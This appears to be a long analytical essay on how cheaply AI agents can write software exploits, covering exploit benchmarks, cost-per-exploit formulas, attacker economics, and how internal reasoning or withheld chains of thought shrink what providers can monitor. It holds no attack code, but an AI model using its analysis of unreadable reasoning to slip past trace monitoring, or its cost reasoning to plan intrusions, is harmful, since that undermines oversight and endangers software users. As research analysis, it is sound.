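# AI exploit development: does attacking become cheaper to scale when the search happens inside the model?

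## Vulnerabilities, exploits and where an AI system searches for them

AI exploit development is the use of AI models to write code that takes advantage of flaws in software. Security teams write such code to learn which flaws they must repair first, and intruders write it to break into other people's computers. For decades, both depended on a small pool of specialists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page of a programme that gives selected defenders access to the company's strongest security models, says many flaws lasted a long time because few people had the skill to find and exploit them. General-purpose models now do a large part of this work, often for tens to thousands of dollars. Where the search for a working attack takes place partly determines how much cheaper attacking becomes and who can still notice an attack being prepared.

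### From flaw to break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do what it should not. Many do no harm for years because ordinary use never triggers them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library used by many online services. The researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

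A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger a flaw, usually with an input that crashes the program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this establishes only that the bug is reachable, and an attacker may have no way to do harm with it. An exploit, by contrast, is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain an ability the attacker should not have, such as reading another user's files or running the attacker's own programs.

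ExploitBench gives an idea of how far a vulnerability is from a working exploit. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built the test around 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It splits the work into 16 abilities on five tiers, which *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) sets out in a table. On the lowest tier, the model's input reaches the faulty lines, and on the second it makes the program misbehave. On the third, the model gains limited access to memory inside the browser's protective sandbox, on the fourth it gains access to memory outside the sandbox, and on the fifth it can run arbitrary code. Several widely available models used to fail to get past the sandbox. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports a score of 100% for that model.

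Turning a flaw into a working exploit took expertise because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, a single flaw often permits only one forbidden action, and modern defences make one such action nearly useless by itself. The exploit writer has to find several flaws that fit together, which requires knowing the program, the operating system and the defences well. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model they tested, wrote exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. But in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, the model found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network and, after several thousand scans, had not managed to exploit any of them.

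A working exploit only gives an attacker a way in. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* lists the tasks in an intrusion as getting the first foothold, moving to other machines, keeping access and taking data out. These tasks happen inside a network whose owners may be watching, and they require different skills from reading source code.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so someone has to discover it before it can be exploited. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that some users have not yet patched, so attackers can skip discovery. Carlini and colleagues call the patch a roadmap to the bug. Users who have not updated are protected by the time an attacker needs to turn the patch into a working exploit. If an expert needs three weeks to do this, users have that long to update.

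### How an agent works on the problem

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI model that works in steps and uses tools, for example to run code and read the result. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described an early agent design called Naptime, which gave the model tools made for security research and a way to check its answers automatically.

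By 2026 the scaffolding had become simple. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It revises the guess and repeats the process as needed, then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with a proof of concept. An attempt, from prompt to final result, is called a run, and the record of its reasoning text, tool calls and their results is called a trace.

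The output is worth having because a verifier automatically checks that an exploit or bug report works. Without one, a run ends in a confidently worded report that somebody has to read and test. For memory errors the check is close to perfect, because standard tools halt a program when it touches memory it should not. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such bugs found by an earlier model, and all were real. Exploits are also easy to check because, as Heelan explains, an exploit creates an ability that the program should not have, so the verifier can run the exploit and look for that ability. ExploitBench scores its attempts this way, with no human or AI judge, and repeats the harder checks under changed conditions so that exploits relying on a hardcoded lucky value fail.

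Other flaws give no such signal. A login page that admits the wrong person runs as coded, without crashing, and only someone who knows what the page is for can recognize the mistake. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview finds such flaws reliably, but that the researchers lose their near-perfect way of confirming them. An accurate verifier lowers costs because it lets an operator discard a hundred bad attempts without paying anyone to review them. Heelan lists such a verifier among the conditions for turning money into exploits at scale.

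### Tokens and the price of failed runs

Companies that sell access to models price it by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes, which is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page lists $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. An agent can use many tokens because it reads files, writes out reasoning and takes in test results, and text from earlier steps carries over into later ones. In experiments with two models that newer ones have since overtaken, Heelan allowed each run up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with one of the models.

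Most of the money goes on runs that lead nowhere or repeat what another run has already done. The run that solved Heelan's hardest task cost about $50, but four were going in parallel, and Heelan puts the true cost nearer $150. Carlini and colleagues made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have picked out that run beforehand.

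Neither $50 nor $20,000 is really the price of the OpenBSD flaw. The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, and if there were forty, the total comes to about $500 per finding. This is still not the cost of a working exploit. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, lets an attacker crash a machine, which is far less than controlling it. The relevant measure for the economics of attack is the cost per working exploit, which is all spending on a search, including failed runs, divided by the number of working exploits it produced. Published figures often measure something else, and they seldom include the wages of the people who set up the search.

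### On the board, at home, in the head

Writing an exploit consists largely of trying things and discarding them, and this can happen in different places. A chess player can test an idea by playing it in a game, but the opponent sees the move and the player cannot take it back. The player could instead try a hundred lines of play on a board at home the evening before, out of the opponent's sight, though this would take the whole evening. The player can also work out the lines mentally, without moving any pieces.

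In live search, the attacker tries options against the target's own systems, where the target can log them. Heelan stresses that one wrong action can end the attack, because the defenders notice and throw the intruder out. In offline search, the attacker tries options on a private copy of the software, out of the target's sight, as Carlini and colleagues did in their sealed containers. A mistake there only wastes tokens. Much exploit development can happen offline, but most of what follows a break-in has to happen live because nobody has a copy of the victim's network to practise on.

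Internal search means weighing and discarding options inside the model's computation, without writing text or calling tools. A reasoning model normally writes out a chain of thought before it acts or answers, using it as a scratch pad. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, works out that the product is 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7. A stronger model might write 3 and 7 at once. Perhaps it considered and rejected 5 and 5 internally, or perhaps the wrong pair never came up. We can't tell which from the text, so a shorter chain of thought is weak evidence of internal search. Raschka leans towards the second kind of explanation for short reasoning in general, and compares it to a well-prepared student who needs less notepaper in an exam.

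Better evidence comes from tests in which the model can't write any reasoning before its answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" is chain of thought) describes how to enforce this with prompts and output limits, and measures a question's difficulty by the time people need to answer it. In a follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT time horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 34% of chess puzzles this way and GPT-6 Astra solved 78%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran mathematics problems under the same restriction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute found that Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute adds that Astra's figure may be too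 high if some of the problems were in its training data.

That jump is big but uneven. Under the same ban, Astra solved only 31% of sudokus, and it did no better than GPT-5.5 (87% against 88%) on a set of short command-line tasks grouped with the security questions. None of these tests involves writing an exploit for a large program, which may take hundreds of dependent steps.

Models of the usual design also have a limit on how many steps of reasoning they can do in a row without writing anything down. They compute each token with a fixed number of layers, so a chain of reasoning with more steps than that has to pass through written text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without readable intermediate steps. Other designs raise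 the limit. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses COCONUT, an experimental design that feeds the model's internal state straight back into its first layer in place of words. Doing this for a thousand steps would make the longest unreadable computation a thousand times as long.

Astra is nowhere near that. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reported that part of the model passes its data through the same layers several times before producing any text, a technique called looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a 2023 model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* therefore treats looping as a bounded step towards unreadable reasoning, and the size of that step as the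 point to debate.

### Reasoning that the provider keeps

When people who use these models see little or no reasoning text, the search has usually still happened in text that the model's provider, the company that runs the model for its users, holds but does not show them. This text is called withheld reasoning. Raschka notes that OpenAI has withheld most of it since o1, its first reasoning model. Anthropic leaves the text out on its newer models unless the user asks for a summary, and encrypts it on several of them, so a person who inspects a saved transcript cannot read the reasoning.

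Customers still pay for reasoning text that they cannot see. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide says that hidden reasoning tokens are billed, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* guide says that customers who get a summary pay for the full original. An answer on OpenAI's user forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which 3,000 hidden tokens and a 300-token reply are billed as about 3,300 output tokens.

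Withheld reasoning is text that the provider can read but outsiders cannot. OpenAI, for example, says that it monitors Astra's chains of thought. The provider may therefore have a full written record even when the user's screen shows no reasoning. Internal search produces no text, so the provider has nothing to read either. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider, any written reasoning stays with whoever runs the model.

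### Two questions, cost and visibility

Real attacks mix all three kinds of search. An agent may pick a suspicious function without explaining why, reason about it in text, test the idea on a private copy, and hand over an exploit that somebody then has to adapt against the live target. The proportions can shift as models improve. *On the money*, by the security researcher noperator, describes a tool that rediscovers a known Linux kernel flaw by reading the code without running it, in a couple of minutes and for about three dollars. Reading replaced testing on a copy in that case, though rediscovering a known bug is easier than finding a new one. Internal search can likewise replace some of the attempts, but the exploit must still be run to confirm that it works.

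The question about internal search therefore has two parts, whether it lowers the cost per working exploit and whether it leaves less for anyone else to see. Either can change without the other. For example, a cut in token prices makes attacks cheaper but doesn't shorten the traces. Withholding the reasoning hides it from the user, who still pays the same amount.

Internal search could reduce both the number of billable tokens and the written trace, because the model discards bad options before writing them down. But the computation still costs money. In Raschka's example of a looped model, sending data twice through 22 layers takes about as much computing as sending it once through 44, and a provider can recover that cost through the price per token. A model might also write half as much per run but need just as many runs, each full of the same long tool results. The bill would then hardly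 change, but the trace would lose the text that explained what the agent was trying to do.

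## What economic reasoning predicts when search gets cheaper

Someone who breaks into computers for money has to find a flaw, write an exploit for it, check that the exploit works, get it to a target, profit from the access, and accept some risk of getting caught. Cheaper search lowers the cost of only some of these steps, so the effect on the total cost depends on how much of it went to search.

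### Costs paid once and costs paid per target

An attacker usually pays only once for finding a flaw, writing an exploit and checking it, because the same exploit works on every machine with that flaw until the owner installs a patch. Reaching a target and operating inside it cost something every time. For an attack on N targets, the sum is roughly:

*total cost = (finding + writing + checking) + N × (reaching + operating) + expected cost of getting caught*

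The same expense can be a one-off cost in one attack and a cost per target in another. Finding an N-day flaw costs little because the patch shows where it was. But if every target runs its own software, such as a shop's home-made ordering site, the attacker has to search each one separately, and finding flaws becomes a cost per target.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, sorted attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims because each one takes individual work. Herley points out that few types of attack scale, but everyone sees those few daily because they reach millions of people. Another of Herley's papers, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that non-scalable attackers reach far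 fewer people and so need victims who are worth much more than average.

For either kind of attack to be profitable, the average gain across all attempts, including failures, has to exceed the average cost. Herley's costs include picking out profitable victims and turning access into money, and both are higher than they look. Suppose one potential victim in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker then has to find an outward sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among the rest. Stolen bank passwords show why turning access into money is costly. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves depend on intermediaries who pass the money on before that happens, and the supply of intermediaries limits the business. Herley wrote before language models could do any of this work, but a cheaper exploit still doesn't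 help a gang that is short of intermediaries.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives rough costs for ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Hardware and software cost a few thousand dollars a month, a group that rents its ransomware may hand over about 20% of each ransom, and a ready-made exploit might cost $10,000 to $50,000, depending on how new and reliable it is. Groups also have to pay their staff even when an attack brings in no ransom. Getting an exploit for the price of running a model would save such a group a meaningful amount, but only on one of its several expenses.

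In the simple model of *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack is profitable only if the reward times the chance of escaping detection exceeds the cost of the attack. With an invented reward of $10,000 and a cost of $1,000 per attempt, defenders make attacking unprofitable once they stop more than 90% of attempts. If an attempt costs $100, they have to stop more than 99%. Cheaper attacks therefore require a higher detection rate, even if attackers get no better at hiding.

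In that model, a detected attacker loses only the prize. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) subtracts the expected cost of attribution or retaliation separately from the cost of development, which seems more realistic. Someone deterred by the prospect of prison stays deterred even when exploits become free. In the same model, stronger defences drive out ordinary attackers but can increase what a highly capable attacker gains by inventing a new way in.

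Adding up costs assumes that an attacker can get every item at some price, but a group with no exploit writer and no contact who sells exploits can't. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divide an attack into seven stages. They argue that the expensive stages, such as months of expert work on a zero-day, have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. They see the main danger as more groups being able to attempt the whole chain if AI makes those stages cheap. They propose tracking the cost of a typical set of attacks over time, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods.

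### The cost of one working exploit

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, supply the basic formula for a search in which most runs fail. It is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If one run in 50 succeeds, an operator should expect to pay for 50. If no run ever succeeds, the cost is infinite however little each run costs. Erol and colleagues had ordinary test questions in mind, and for exploits the formula needs an extra term for the people involved:

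*cost per working exploit = (average cost of a run ÷ success rate) + human set-up and checking per exploit*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team makes 500 runs at $20 each, including the cost of running the verifier, and gets ten working exploits. The runs cost $10,000, and staff time costs $3,000 for setting up the search and $2,000 for checking the results. Each exploit therefore costs $1,500, of which $1,000 is for runs and $500 is for staff time. Now suppose that written reasoning accounts for a fifth of the cost of each run, and that a new model does all of this reasoning internally.

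| Change (all figures invented) | Cost of a run | Runs per exploit | Cost of runs | Human cost | Total per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | 50 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Written reasoning vanishes, internal computation is free | $16 | 50 | $800 | $500 | $1,300 |
| Written reasoning vanishes, internal computation eats half the saving | $18 | 50 | $900 | $500 | $1,400 |
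| Written reasoning vanishes, runs succeed a fifth less often | $16 | 62.5 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Runs cost the same but succeed twice as often | $20 | 25 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Runs cost nothing at all | $0 | 50 | $0 | $500 | $500 |

Internal search can lower the total cost only by making runs cheaper or by making more of them succeed. The verifier has to run in every case. Cheaper runs can save at most what the written reasoning cost. Here that is a fifth of the $1,000 spent on runs, or 13% of the total, and the team would save all of it only if internal computation were free, which it isn't. If a model that reasons internally also has slightly worse judgment, that could wipe out the saving.

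The maximum saving is an even smaller share of the cost of a whole attack. If the team uses its exploit on 100 targets and spends a hypothetical $250 on each, the attack costs $26,500 including the exploit, and saving $200 on the exploit cuts that by less than 1%. With a single target, the same $200 would be 11% of the total. Cheaper exploits therefore matter most to attackers who have few targets to spread the cost over.

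The human term usually gets too little attention, though where people have to check a model's findings, their time can easily cost as much as the model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) estimates this cost for the 112 Firefox bug reports from Anthropic's earlier search. At half an hour to two hours per report and $100 to $250 per hour of an expert's time, checking them all would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 of the reports as vulnerabilities, so checking comes to between $255 and $2,545 for each accepted report. These figures rest on assumed wages and hours, and an attacker with a good verifier could avoid much of the expense.

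Dividing by a single success rate also treats all runs as equally likely to succeed, but some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows how such differences raise the cost per solved task. Suppose that half of a model's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. After one attempt at each task, nine out of ten unsolved tasks are hard, so the second round of attempts has a much lower success rate than the first. It raises the average cost per solved task from 2 to about 2.5 times the price of an attempt.

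Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 programming tasks. With one attempt per task, each solved task cost about $0.70. Allowing a fourth attempt solved a few more, at about $10.14 for each additional one. The tasks involved repairing software, so the dollar figures can't be assumed to apply to exploits. The selection effect would still apply, because the easy flaws are exploited first, so the average cost reported for a search understates what the next exploit would cost. Huang's calculation also requires a verifier to check the result before each retry, so that the operator can tell which tasks need another attempt.

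### How much of a run is reasoning

The example assumed that written reasoning makes up a fifth of the cost of a run. For comparison, Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, measured how four agents used tokens across 200 recorded runs. In each run, the agent had to find a flaw in a real program and produce an input that triggers it. Together the runs used 776.6 million tokens. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of them, and reasoning about the vulnerability and how to trigger it took 17.3%. The rest went to activities such as planning, preparing the software, building and running test inputs, and using helper models. The mix differed a lot between agents, with the two biggest activities together taking 44% of the tokens in one agent and 71% in another.

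The 17.3% is a rough guide to how much internal search could replace, and it could be too high or too low. Lu and Chen warn that the shares count everything billed during an activity, including text carried over from earlier steps. A step labelled as reasoning may consist mostly of code the agent read an hour before, and a step labelled as reading may include some fresh reasoning. The labels also depend on judgement. Reasoning's share rose from 4.8% to 17.3% when Lu and Chen revised their labels to include reading code to test a particular suspicion.

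Written reasoning is billed as output, which usually costs more than input (five times as much on GPT-6 Astra's price list), so it can make up a larger share of a run's cost than of its tokens. This doesn't give an exact ceiling on the savings, but silent reasoning alone is unlikely to cut the cost of such runs by a factor of ten, because the agent would still have to read the code and run its tests.

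A model with better judgement might also reduce the largest item by choosing to open fewer files. The trace would then list fewer files, whether or not the model had written down why it chose them.

Lu and Chen's analysis of 67 failed runs suggests that a model that reasons better would save more by failing less often than by writing less. They divided responsibility for each failure among the obstacles they could identify. Reasoning about the vulnerability and its trigger accounted for 40.3%, far more than its share of the tokens, and understanding the code accounted for 28.4%. These are judgements about what blocked the runs, and they don't prove that better reasoning would have made them succeed. A higher success rate counts the same in the formula whether the model writes out the better reasoning or does it internally. The runs also went only as far as a proof of concept, and writing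 a full exploit may divide the effort differently.

### When more tokens mean more exploits

In January 2026, Heelan argued that states and criminal groups should expect their capacity to develop exploits and break into networks to depend on how many tokens they can process in a given time, and no longer on how many hackers they employ. Heelan calls this the industrialisation of intrusion. The claim came from an experiment with QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, in which using more tokens kept solving harder tasks until the money ran out. OpenAI had similarly reported that its bug-finding project, Aardvark, found more and better bugs when it used more tokens.

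Heelan attaches two conditions: the agent must be able to search the space of possible solutions without human help, and it must have a fast, accurate verifier that doesn't involve a person. The search requires a working copy of the software, suitable tools and enough ability for the agent to use extra tokens to explore new solutions. It also helps a great deal if the agent can solve the problem offline and use the solution afterwards. Exploit development meets these conditions well because the software is easy to copy and exploits are easy to check.

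The programmer who writes as antirez argues that more computing doesn't always find more bugs, because repeated runs on the same code eventually exhaust the paths that a given model can think of. After that, the limit is the model's intelligence. antirez contrasts this with guessing at random for a number with a certain property, where guessing eventually succeeds and whoever guesses fastest has the advantage. The example antirez gives is the OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found, which arises only when several separate mistakes combine. Weaker models that antirez tried sometimes pointed at one of the mistakes but never understood how they fitted together, and more runs would not have helped.

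In the formula, this is the case where the success rate is zero and the cost is infinite. Heelan's first condition requires some baseline ability, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Within a given model's ability, spending more on tokens yields more exploits at a rising cost per exploit, as Huang's calculation predicts, but exploits beyond that ability require a better model. An attacker's capacity therefore depends on access to strong models as well as the budget to run them.

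Comparisons of spending with results are consistent with this. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents solved more of the Cybench hacking exercises as their dollar and token budgets grew. But on a test that asks agents to investigate security incidents as defenders, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that runs with DeepSeek's models used. The second result compares different models, so it supports antirez's point about ability. It may also reflect the verifier condition, because an agent in a hacking exercise can tell whether it has found the secret string, while an agent investigating an incident can settle on a plausible wrong answer and never find out.

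Live intrusion meets Heelan's conditions less well, because most of it can't be rehearsed offline and one wrong action can end it. The formula for cost per exploit doesn't work here, because it counts a failure only as the price of one run. In the invented example, an offline failure costs $20, but a live failure can lose the attacker the foothold, the exploit that provided it and everything spent on the operation so far. The risk of being noticed also accumulates with each action. If an intrusion takes 20 actions and each has a 95% chance of going unnoticed (also an invented figure), the chance that all 20 go unnoticed is only 36%.

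Verification is also harder. The attacker can see whether a command worked but has no quick way to test whether anyone noticed it. More tokens can still help by letting the agent think longer before each action, but they can't give it a second attempt under the same conditions. It makes no difference here whether the thinking is written or silent, because the target's logs record only what the agent does.

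Heelan admits that the QuickJS experiments provide little evidence about such tasks, and suggests watching for companies selling agents that keep large online services running entirely by themselves, as an indirect sign. The engineers who do this job also work in systems where one wrong command, such as deleting the main database, can't be undone. If such agents go on sale, the same models can probably do much of an intruder's work inside a network. In January 2026 Heelan knew of no company that had automated the job completely.

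### Software that was not worth attacking

If falling one-off costs matter most to attackers with few targets, their clearest effect should be on software with few users. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, because somebody has to learn how the program works in either case. Little-used programs were easier to break into but had too few users to justify the cost, so attackers have concentrated on popular software.

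Under the formula, an attack breaks even when the number of victims equals the cost of the exploit divided by the profit per victim. Suppose an attacker clears $2 per victim after all other expenses. If a specialist charges $30,000 for an exploit, the program needs 15,000 users for the attack to break even. At the $1,500 of the earlier example, it needs 750. If the written reasoning could be removed at no extra cost, the figure would fall to 650. These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate the relative effects. Handing the work to a model makes a large part of the long tail of less-used programs profitable to attack, and internal search then adds slightly more.

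Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested the idea on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, read all their code for $270, or $1.35 per extension. It reported 54 vulnerabilities, of which people confirmed 19, three of them severe. Model use therefore came to $90 per severe flaw, not counting the time people spent checking. The model could not write the exploits, though later models can, and the researchers judged such attacks too expensive to be worthwhile at the time. When they wrote to the developers of the flawed extensions, only one replied and fixed the problem. Nobody may be watching such software, which would make it attractive to attackers even though each program offers few victims.

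Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to unreliable agents in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. An attacker who can try thousands of systems at almost no additional cost can accept a low success rate. This reasoning is sound for offline attempts, but each failure against a live system gives defenders another chance to notice a pattern.

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a March 2026 essay by Thomas and Erin Ptacek, says the best exploit writers used to work on browsers and phones, where the money and prestige were. They neglected routers, printers and old databases, even though every regional bank and hospital chain runs such systems and fixing some of them means sending a person to press a button. Businesses relied on this neglect when deciding which risks to accept. The essay predicts that attackers will stop choosing their targets carefully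 because they can aim at everything.

None of the experts consulted for the essay disputed the direction, but one expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even when flaws become easy to find, and another pointed out that many techniques have never been written down for a model to learn. Both objections apply more strongly to browsers than to printers, which tend to have fewer layers of defence. They limit the claim about the best-protected software but leave the long-tail argument mostly intact.

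Models may also lower the cost per target. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues observe that attackers have had to choose between treating millions of victims alike and studying one victim closely. A model that reads what it finds on each machine and judges what is valuable would study many victims closely, making part of Herley's non-scalable work scalable. For attacks on many targets, this could matter more than the price of the exploit, because the saving repeats with every victim.

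### What an exploit costs to make and what it sells for

Pesoli and colleagues argue that even if models can write exploits for a few thousand dollars or less, market prices won't fall to that level, at least for the exploits that matter most. They use the word "bugonomics" for the study of how the value of flaws, reports, exploits and repairs changes when one of them becomes cheaper to produce, and they distinguish the cost of making something from the price a buyer will pay for it. The price also depends on how useful it is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether anyone else has it, what legal risks it carries, and whether the buyer could reach the same goal more cheaply.

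Prices at the top of the market support this. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for ways to break into an iPhone, and up to $3 million for Chrome. At those prices, buyers want an exploit chain, which is several exploits that work together. It must get past every layer of defence, work reliably on current versions, go unnoticed and belong to nobody else. A crash report has none of these qualities. Even a working exploit may lack most of them, as did the two crude Firefox exploits that an Anthropic model produced for about $4,000 in a test with some of the browser's protections switched off. Pesoli and colleagues expect the market to split, with unconfirmed reports becoming very cheap, well-documented findings keeping their value because the people who repair software are short of time, and reliable exploit chains remaining a separate and expensive product.

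The distinction holds up, but it gives potential victims less protection than it may seem to. A group that makes its own exploits pays the cost of production, not the price at Crowdfense. High prices also depend on scarcity. If many teams could produce reliable chains for a few thousand dollars, sellers would undercut one another, and buyers would pay a premium only for exclusivity. Pesoli and colleagues say they do not model supply and demand, so they can't rule this out. They also wrote before GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench. That test uses known flaws in one component of Chrome and doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the attack. The score is still evidence that one ingredient of an expensive chain has become less scarce, which should put some downward pressure on the chain's price.

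The remaining part of the bugonomics argument is that attackers take the cheapest reliable route, which is often a substitute for an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, in which intruders got in through a vulnerability in 20% of cases, with stolen login details in 22% and by phishing in 16%. As long as a stolen password costs less than an exploit and works as well, cheaper exploits don't affect attackers who would use the password. Once the exploit costs less, those attackers have a reason to switch. Falling costs may therefore take effect in jumps, at different times for different kinds of target.

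For many flaws, the supply of exploits doesn't seem to have been the main constraint on attacks. The security firm VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 vulnerabilities from 2025. By the end of that year, only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in it had confirmed real-world attacks. Some attacks go unseen and some published exploit code doesn't work, so the true gap is smaller, but attackers evidently left many exploits unused.

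## Benchmarks of exploit writing: success rates and costs

Calculating the cost per working exploit requires the average cost of a run and the share of runs that succeed. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method, can provide both. In May 2026, a working exploit on the largest exploit-writing benchmark cost between about $260 and $1,430, depending on the model, with the software's main protections switched off. Newer models succeed more often, but their developers mostly publish scores and token counts without dollar costs.

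### ExploitBench

All 41 flaws in *ExploitBench*, the test built around Chrome's V8 engine, are N-days. Lee and Brumley (2026) gave each agent the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and ordinary debugging tools, but no proof of concept. They left V8's standard protections on. Each model had three runs at each flaw. They limited each run to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking plus one tool call. They chose a turn limit over a dollar limit because token prices differ so much between companies that prices would have partly determined the results.

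Eight publicly available models could nearly always reach the faulty code, and most could often make V8 misbehave, but none managed to run its own code in the standard set-up. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, did so for 18 of the 41 flaws. In a second set of runs, the test software prompted the agent when it seemed stuck, stopped early or neared its limit, and Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws. Cheng and colleagues, who ran the Anthropic models, count 21 different flaws exploited across the two sets.

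Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average in the standard set-up. Three runs at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. The prompted runs cost $299 each, about $37,000 in total, and added three flaws to the total exploited. An attacker who skipped the 18 flaws already exploited and made three prompted runs at each of the other 23 would still have spent about $7,000 per extra flaw. Huang found the same pattern in programming tasks, where later attempts go mostly to problems that the first attempts could not solve.

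Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw of this kind, so Mythos Preview made these exploits for about a seventh of what they could sell for. Pesoli and colleagues draw the same distinction between cost and price. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, estimates that getting from a crash to full control typically takes years of specialized training.

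The cheapest success in the study cost $17.80, for a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached code execution on one flaw while working inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. That figure can mislead because it excludes the other runs in the same set-up. The 123 runs averaged about $10 each, so exploiting that single flaw cost about $1,200 in total. Mythos Preview exploited the same flaw in all three of its runs, at a median cost of $43.

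More turns would probably not have helped the weaker models. If they had still been making progress when the 300-turn limit stopped them, most failures would have come at turn 300, and Lee and Brumley saw no such pattern. This supports antirez's view that beyond a certain point the model's intelligence is the limiting factor.

Counting exploited flaws also doesn't show how well the exploits work. For one of the flaws, the known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, which is why buyers pay for stability.

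### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. It contains 898 repaired flaws, 520 of them in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs code on a separate target and fetches a secret stored there. Another AI agent then reads the trace to check that the exploit used the intended flaw. Human experts also judged 58 of the traces, and the verdicts of one of the two judging models matched theirs on all 58, while the other's matched on 56.

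Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, solved 15. Wang and colleagues publish estimated costs for every model except Mythos Preview. Each model had one run per task, so its cost per working exploit is its average cost per run multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of tasks it solved.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 898 | Average cost of a successful run | Average cost of all runs | Cost per working exploit |
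|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

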